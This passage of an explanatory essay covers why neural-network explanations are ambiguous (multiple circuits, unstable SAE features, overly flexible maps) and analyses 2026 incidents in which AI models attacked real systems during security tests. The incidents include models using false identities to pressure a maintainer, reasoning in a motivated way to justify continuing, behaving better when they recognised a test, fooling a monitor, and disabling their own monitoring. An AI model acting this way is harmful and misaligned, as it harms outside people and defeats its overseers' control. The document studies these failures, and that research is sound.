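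| Unstable job | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One engineer deletes neurons 3 and 4 and finds that every decision stays the same. She concludes that the network checks for missed payments without an unstable job, or an unstable job without missed payments. A colleague deletes neurons 1 and 2 instead, with the same result. He concludes that the network checks whether at least one sign is present but not both. Each has found a circuit that reproduces every decision, and the two circuits share no neurons.

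The labels are ambiguous too. Neuron 3 takes the values 0, 1 and 2. An engineer describing all four neurons with yes-or-no labels could call neuron 3 "at least one sign", which is true for values 1 and 2, or "both signs", which is true only for 2. Either label fits all four files because neurons 1 and 2 already determine the decision.

### 45,543 readings of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for such alternatives in networks that had learned XOR. One of these networks had two layers of three neurons each. The researchers ran every possible circuit in it without the rest of the network, and 85 circuits always gave the right answer. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, a yes-or-no function such as "and", keeping the labels consistent from one layer to the next. Each circuit had about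 536 consistent labelings on average, for a total of 45,543.

They also searched in the other direction, from an algorithm to neurons that could be carrying out its steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, and both had perfect matches in the same network, 159 in total. All these counts include cases where different neurons could be carrying out the same algorithm, which Méloux and colleagues also treat as conflicting explanations.

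Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five, even though the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one. The number fell when a network had to learn up to four logic functions at once, perhaps because it then had less spare capacity. A language model is vastly larger than these networks but also does vastly more, so it is hard to say whether it would have more explanations or fewer. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but they think anyone who expects this has to show why. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

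### Different features from the same activations

Explaining a model with an SAE means relying on a second network, whose training starts from random numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the random start matters. They trained two SAEs on the same activations from a small language model, Pythia 160M, in the same order, then paired their features to make the pairs as similar as possible overall.

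A feature in an SAE has two directions, one for detecting it and one for rebuilding the activations from it. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if each direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding direction of its partner. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Only 42% of the features met this standard, and 30% did in a larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B.

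Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar feature in another SAE responded to short runs of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have found the first feature.

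The overlap depends on the design. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features overlapped less than those trained with the older penalty on total strength. Earlier studies had found over 90% overlap between small SAEs of the older kind in GPT-2. Longer training increased the overlap, but adding more features reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

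A later study makes this less alarming. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features that reappear from one random start to the next carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. Groups of them also tend to cover the same part of the activation space, much as two people can describe places on the same map using different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

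If these results carry over to the bank's model, two SAEs would probably share the strongest features in the loan answer but differ in many of the minor ones. The bank could check this by training a second SAE. It could also use the model's own neurons, as Cammarata recommends, since the weights already define them. The engineers would still have to choose how to group and label the neurons.

### A map that can fit any algorithm

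Researchers often express an explanation as a simple algorithm plus a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, an approach called causal abstraction. In the earlier example, GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone. A simple algorithm for this task uses one internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other person.

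To test this, a researcher uses the map to locate the variable in the activations and replaces its value with the one from a sentence where the first person named is the giver. If the explanation is right, the model should change its answer from "Mary" to "John". The score is the share of replacements that have the predicted effect.

The result depends heavily on what kinds of map the researcher allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map will do, there is always one that fits the network perfectly to any algorithm for the same task. The theorem has five conditions:

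1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, as is true of texts.
2. No two inputs give the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, there are some activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, for the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network does the task correctly.

If every input leaves unique activations, as the second condition requires, a complicated enough map can identify the input from them and run the algorithm itself. It can then choose activations that produce the right answer, which exist because of the third condition. Because the map is running the algorithm, the test provides almost no information about how the network computes its answer.

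The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second condition almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights if its numbers have unlimited precision, though numbers in a real computer have limited precision. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold for language models in practice.

Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. They used another neural network as the map and fitted the algorithm for the sentences about giving to Pythia models with random weights. The swaps worked 100% of the time, including on sentences held back from the map's training, although those had the same structure as the training sentences. When they allowed only linear maps, which here could rotate or reflect the activations but not bend them, the fit was nearly perfect only in a fully trained model.

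A high score for a very flexible map is therefore weak evidence, much like a good reconstruction score for a natural language autoencoder.

### Choosing between explanations

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the trivial fits, but it assumes that the network stores information linearly, and researchers have found concepts that networks apparently store in other ways. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because there is no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Researchers could at least report the map's complexity along with the score. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a map with eight layers fitted the algorithm at every stage of training, while maps with one or two layers fitted it perfectly only later. If a simpler map is enough after training, the network has probably learned some of the computation that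 the more complex map did earlier.

Testing an explanation on new kinds of input can also expose its gaps. Suppose the bank starts entering 2 in its four-neuron network when an applicant has missed two payments. Each engineer's circuit then gets one of two files wrong. If the job is stable, the whole network outputs 2 and flags the file for review, but neurons 3 and 4 alone output 0. If the job is unstable, the whole network outputs 0 and does not flag the file, but neurons 1 and 2 alone output 1.

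An intervention leads to the same conclusion. On a file with one missed payment and a stable job, the first engineer would expect switching off neuron 1 to remove the review. It does not, because neurons 3 and 4 still produce an output of 1. The better explanation is that the network contains two mechanisms that can replace each other, similar to the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers who leave parts out of an explanation should have to show that those parts have no effect. Preferring the smallest circuit would not have helped, since both circuits have two neurons.

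One can also accept that several explanations are valid. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Explanations can also differ in their level of detail, so a description of a model's grammar rules and a description of its neurons can both be valid.

Interpretability researchers have had a dispute of this kind. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate pathways that are dormant when the model runs normally, so that a successful test gives a false picture of the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that explanations based on such tests still let people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues think the two sides disagree because they want explanations for different purposes.

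Their point applies to the bank too. Both engineers would correctly tell an applicant with one missed payment and a stable job that the file would not have needed a review if the applicant had made the payment. The applicant doesn't need to know which circuit is involved, but someone who planned to change the network's decisions by editing neuron 1 would need to know about the other circuit, because an edit that ignored it would fail.

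### How hard it is to find the best circuit

Even if everyone agreed on what makes one circuit better than another, finding the best one could take too long. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve a preference for plural verbs. Ruling out a smaller group among them by trying every combination would take 2²⁰⁰ tests, or about 10⁶⁰.

In their 2025 paper *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham asked whether any method could avoid this kind of search. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, networks made only of feedforward layers. For many versions of the problem, they proved that no method is fast on every network unless P equals NP.

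P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP.

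Finding the smallest circuit that preserves the output for a single input is NP-hard because neurons can act as logic gates. Neuron 4 in the bank's network, for example, is 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. One can therefore convert a logic puzzle into a network that has a small working circuit only if the puzzle has a solution, so a method that quickly found the smallest circuit in every network would also quickly solve every such puzzle. Finding a circuit that works for all inputs is at least as hard. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that, for many of these problems, even an approximate answer is hard to guarantee.

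They also found that for many problems, the search does not become fast even when the circuit is small. These proofs need a stronger assumption than that P and NP are different. FPT is the class of problems that become fast to solve when a chosen quantity, such as the size of the circuit, stays small. The class W[1] contains all of FPT, and the proofs depend on the unproven assumption that it also contains harder problems.

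More modest questions can be much easier to answer. An engineer could remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit still produces the original output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change it. This takes at most one run per neuron. The circuit may be far from the smallest, but it could still be useful. For some cases, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers stronger guarantees, with automated ways to find circuits that have provable properties.

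The hardness proofs concern the worst case and use networks built to encode difficult logic puzzles. Training may produce networks that are easier to search, for instance because a few parts have most of the effect. Logic puzzles are also hard in the worst case, but chip designers routinely solve very large ones with standard software. Nobody has proved that trained language models are easy to search. Researchers find useful circuits in them, usually without knowing whether a smaller or better one exists.

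### How complete an explanation has to be

One research programme aims to explain whole networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Supporters hope that a full account would let researchers rule out, for example, a mechanism for deceiving people, because being sure that a model has no such mechanism requires knowing what all of its mechanisms do. Researchers could also reuse a good set of parts for every later question about the model.

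In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had given up this aim as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues write that they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, both their own and others'. SAEs still made substantial errors that showed no sign of going away. Backup components made the results of interventions hard to interpret. Models had also begun to use long chains of thought, repeated sampling and outside tools, which made the process behind an output far more complicated than a single pass through the network.

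In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that in the first half of 2024 his team had worked on making SAEs rebuild activations more accurately without learning much about whether SAEs were useful. The team now starts from a practical problem, chooses a measurable task that would show progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose safety tests found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time. But the model had become good at recognising tests, and when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with being tested from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

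The Sonnet example shows that people can improve a safety test with a very incomplete understanding of the model. It is weaker as an explanation, because the vector might have changed the model's behaviour through some side effect. Nanda and his colleagues say that ruling this out is a core difficulty. Even if they ruled it out, they would know that recognising the test had mattered, but not how the model recognised it.

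Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change, which Lindsey described in December 2026. He cites the decline in what models reveal in their written reasoning, and a growing need to find out why models have misbehaved and to explain the causes to the public. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of its situation influenced it. The team still does basic science, but it now studies models at several levels of abstraction instead of relying on one complete breakdown into parts.

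Critics of this approach worry that it will discourage important discoveries. A commenter in the online discussion of DeepMind's post argues that the practical benefits of the greatest breakthroughs are nearly impossible to foresee, and asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to foresee them before developing their theories. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both could be right, since the first is talking about the greatest discoveries and the second about progress in general.

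The two camps are closer than they may seem. Nanda and Lindsey both co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and the DeepMind team still calls full reverse engineering "one bet among several". *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on it. If Cammarata is right that neurons are already readable, then superposition, one of the obstacles on DeepMind's list, is a smaller problem than the team thought. The problems with backup components and long, many-step tasks would remain.

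How complete an explanation the bank needs depends on what it wants to claim. To show that the missed payments raised the chance of rejection, it needs one careful comparison. Showing that the applicant's nationality played no part is harder. The bank can change the nationality in the file and run the model again, but a name, an address or an unusual turn of phrase could carry the same information, and somebody has to think of testing each one. Nanda still considers SAEs good at suggesting possibilities nobody had thought of. They could help the bank add to its list of tests, but they couldn't show that the list was complete.

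## What have developers with full access learned from real incidents?

Developers with full access have traced some strange model behaviour to specific faults in training, but they have not fully explained the most serious incidents of 2026. Anthropic, for example, has the weights, logs and training data of its Claude models, and some of the best interpretability tools. If lack of access were the only obstacle, Anthropic should be able to explain every Claude output.

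### English questions, Russian answers

Versions of Claude Opus 4.6 saved partway through training sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. To find out why, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into text.

One user's message mentioned vodka, and the model answered in Russian. The word "vodka" does not appear to have caused this. The NLA's descriptions already mentioned Russian at tokens before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced the word with "champagne".

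They also counted the languages named in the NLA's descriptions of five conversations that had each switched to a different language. The language of the eventual answer came up well before the model wrote anything in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. NLA descriptions often contain made-up details, but if the languages had been made up at random, the wrong ones would have appeared too.

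The descriptions suggested that the model had treated the user as a native Russian speaker because of weak clues. The researchers suspected that the fine-tuning data included foreign prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would do better if it could guess the original language from small traces in the English. The researchers later found such examples in the training data.

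This is good evidence because the hypothesis led to a specific prediction about the data that could easily have been wrong. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would be a stricter test. The finding also explains the habit better than it explains any one answer. It doesn't explain what in the "champagne" message still pointed to Russian, or why the model switched languages only some of the time.

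### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Each time, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the real internet reachable.

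Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July and described them as closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so it seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

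The investigators read the transcripts, including the chains of thought, asked the model follow-up questions at various points, edited transcripts and reran the model from the edited point, and examined activations. Anthropic trusts the chains of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That choice is slightly uncomfortable, since the July explanation had relied on the chains of thought.

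### Rerunning the model with different evidence

The incident that worried Anthropic most was a run of about 1,880 actions in which Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software and entered an outside company's database. To test whether the model could recognise the real internet, the investigators showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning had identified only 1% as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%.

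Anthropic concludes that the context had biased the model's interpretation of the evidence. But part of the difference may have been reasonable, because the original prompt contained the false statement about internet access, which the fresh copies were not given.

The reruns tested more directly what affected the model's actions.

| Edit to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Signs that the network is real, just before the model commits to its plan | It wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but still acted outside the exercise in about 45%, as it did without the edit |
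| A plain statement that it is contacting a computer on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |
| A reminder of which systems are in scope, in the latest turn | It stopped in 90% of reruns |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% of reruns |

Strong signs of a real network changed what the model wrote but not what it did, which suggests that it did not attack only because it mistook the internet for a simulation. But a plain statement did stop the original plan, so the July explanation was at least partly right. The reminders point to a further cause, which Anthropic calls a "momentum effect". After a few more turns of its own activity, the model was much less likely to follow the instruction.

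Reruns can reveal a lot about an incident, as they did after Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. The model acted against the company in about 69% of unedited reruns, and in about 67% when the investigators added evidence that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read and changed nothing. A firm note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, but it wrongly assumed that it had permission.

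### What the activations added

Anthropic's interpretability tools gave only weak evidence. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated for 234 actions. For 44 of these, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the environment was real. Another tool, the template lens, measures how strongly an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. It found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

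Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, though they weakly suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. A less troubling interpretation is that the results the model saw came from real systems, so its activations could have contained signs of a real system even if the model never concluded that the system was real. Some NLA descriptions of its answers to follow-up questions also mentioned "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so the NLA may only have described the text.

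Mythos 5's unreliable written reasoning also made one of Anthropic's monitors much less effective, although reading a chain of thought usually helps a monitor. The monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the investigators removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

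### The UK AI Security Institute's investigation

In July 2026, AISI discovered a similar incident in its own tests. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run a security challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 involved Mythos 5 and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

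Unlike Anthropic's partner, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Its August report lists several contributing factors, including the model's persistence, the open internet and the lack of an explicit rule against such behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to treat the task as having no permitted solution. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the model did similar things in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI wrote at the time that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world.

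In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on the same day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one transcript in detail and then the other eight. AISI's analysis is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The two groups shared their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent investigators would be.

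When an agent's transcript gets too long, the software replaces the earlier text with a summary, and the agent continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its harmful code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulated environment. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

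With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models they compared also attacked often in situations where they had said an attack would cause harm.

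For the five other models, the result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, including Mythos 5. The original summaries had also described real people with words such as "persona", but the researchers replaced these with neutral wording before every test, so the results don't show how much the original wording contributed to the incident.

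Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons when asked why it thought the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the maintainer's project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. They conclude that the model "likely engages in a form of 'motivated reasoning'", for two reasons. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so lack of ability does not explain them, and every invalid argument supported the conclusion that would allow the model to carry on.

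The second reason is weaker than it looks. The maintainer was a real person, so sound arguments for that conclusion were easy to find, and most bad arguments would probably support the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A useful control would be a test in which the maintainer is simulated and the model has a reason to conclude that the maintainer is real.

### The search for a cause in training

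Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion helps complete the task. They call their evidence relatively indirect, because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Anthropic, which did have that information, reports in its September assessment that it searched the reinforcement learning of several models for milder forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules. For Mythos 5, an automatic classifier flagged 3.4% of training episodes early on, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% near the end. If training had directly rewarded such reasoning, the rate would probably have risen, so this result counts against the simplest version of AISI's hypothesis. However, the classifier could have missed subtle cases, and none of the examples was nearly as severe as the incident.

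Anthropic also compared its models in 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, scoring them from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, better than most of the older models, which scored about 4.5 to 5.9. But Mythos 5 took harmful actions most readily in Anthropic's simulation of the incidents, so a general tendency towards biased reasoning can't fully explain its behaviour. Anthropic found no single root cause and writes that it does not fully understand why the problem was so severe in this model.

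### Why newer models behaved better

Anthropic and AISI both found that newer Claude models took harmful actions less often in simulations. Their percentages are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, while AISI counted only attempts to complete an attack.

| Model | Anthropic: runs with a severely harmful action | AISI: runs with an attempt to complete an attack |
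|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Better training is one possible reason. In its September assessment, Anthropic proposes that changes to its reinforcement learning and alignment training reduced biased reasoning. As evidence, it reports that adding more alignment exercises lowered the scores on scenarios that the exercises did not include.

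The newer models may also have held back because they were better at recognising a test. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. But a model that suspects its surroundings are fake may also be more likely to take harmful actions. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

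AISI's report and Anthropic's September assessment disagree less about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated was responsible than the news site XenoSpectrum suggests in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI does not rule out better training, and Anthropic calls its explanation a hypothesis and is cautious about applying results from simulations to the real world. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need tests that the models can't recognise, or a way to remove the recognition without changing anything else.

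### Why one long run is harder to explain than a habit

The language switching happened repeatedly, so the researchers could change one word, rerun the model and compare five separate conversations. They could then search the training data for a pattern that would produce the switching.

The Mythos 5 run happened only once. Even if the model had a 99% chance of repeating each of its 1,881 actions, a full rerun would have about a 6 in a billion chance (0.99¹⁸⁸¹) of following the same path. With a complete log of the random draws, investigators could reproduce the model's text, but not how the outside world would have responded to a different action. They therefore restarted the model from chosen points and used another model to simulate the responses. Each restart kept the transcript up to that point, including the model's earlier misconduct, which may have encouraged the model to continue.

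Reruns can also show that a reasonable explanation of a single event reveals little about how the model generally behaves. In another of the September incidents, an internal Anthropic research model was attacking outside systems when it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. The obvious explanation is that it realised the target was real. The reruns partly support this, because the model never stopped when the investigators replaced the name with a fictitious one. But with the real name, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns.

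Anthropic could not determine whether the model's decisions to stop or continue were independent of each other, so it is unclear how often the model would stop in a longer run. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If its decisions all depended on the same earlier reasoning, a model that did not stop at first might never stop. The name helped make stopping possible, but the model usually saw it and carried on. Nobody has identified what was different in the original run.

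OpenAI, too, said in October 2026 that it had no satisfying explanation for the behavior of one agent that had weakened the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

The bank's loan answer is closer to the language switching in this respect, because the prompt is short and the decision takes one token.

### What an operator could have found alone

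If the models in these cases had been open-weight and an operator had saved the full transcripts, the operator could have repeated much of the work on its own hardware.

| Finding | Could the operator have reached it alone? |
|---|---|
| The model inferred a foreign first language before answering | Yes, with an NLA for that model |
| Faulty translations in the training data matched the habit | No, because this requires the training data |
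| Opus 4.7 acted on a mistaken assumption about permission | Yes, by editing the transcript and rerunning the model |
| Mythos 5's actions did not follow its stated beliefs | Yes, by the same method |
| Mythos 5's activations contained possible signs of doubt | Yes, with the same uncertainty about what they mean |
| Biased reasoning did not increase during training | No, because this requires the training records |
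| More alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning | No, not for the original training, though the operator could test the effect of its own fine-tuning |

AISI's work supports this division. Its researchers lacked detailed knowledge of the training, but they used mainly transcripts, reruns and direct questions to reach a conclusion similar to Anthropic's about how Mythos 5 reasoned. They could only guess where the tendency came from. AISI also had access to the full chain of thought and permission to turn off the filters that block security work, which ordinary customers of a hosted model usually lack. Operators of open-weight models can read the full chain of thought and turn off such filters without permission.

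The operator would still need people or software to spot the problem in its logs. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that included the fourth incident. Anthropic found that incident in August while preparing transcripts for METR's independent review of the incidents. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.
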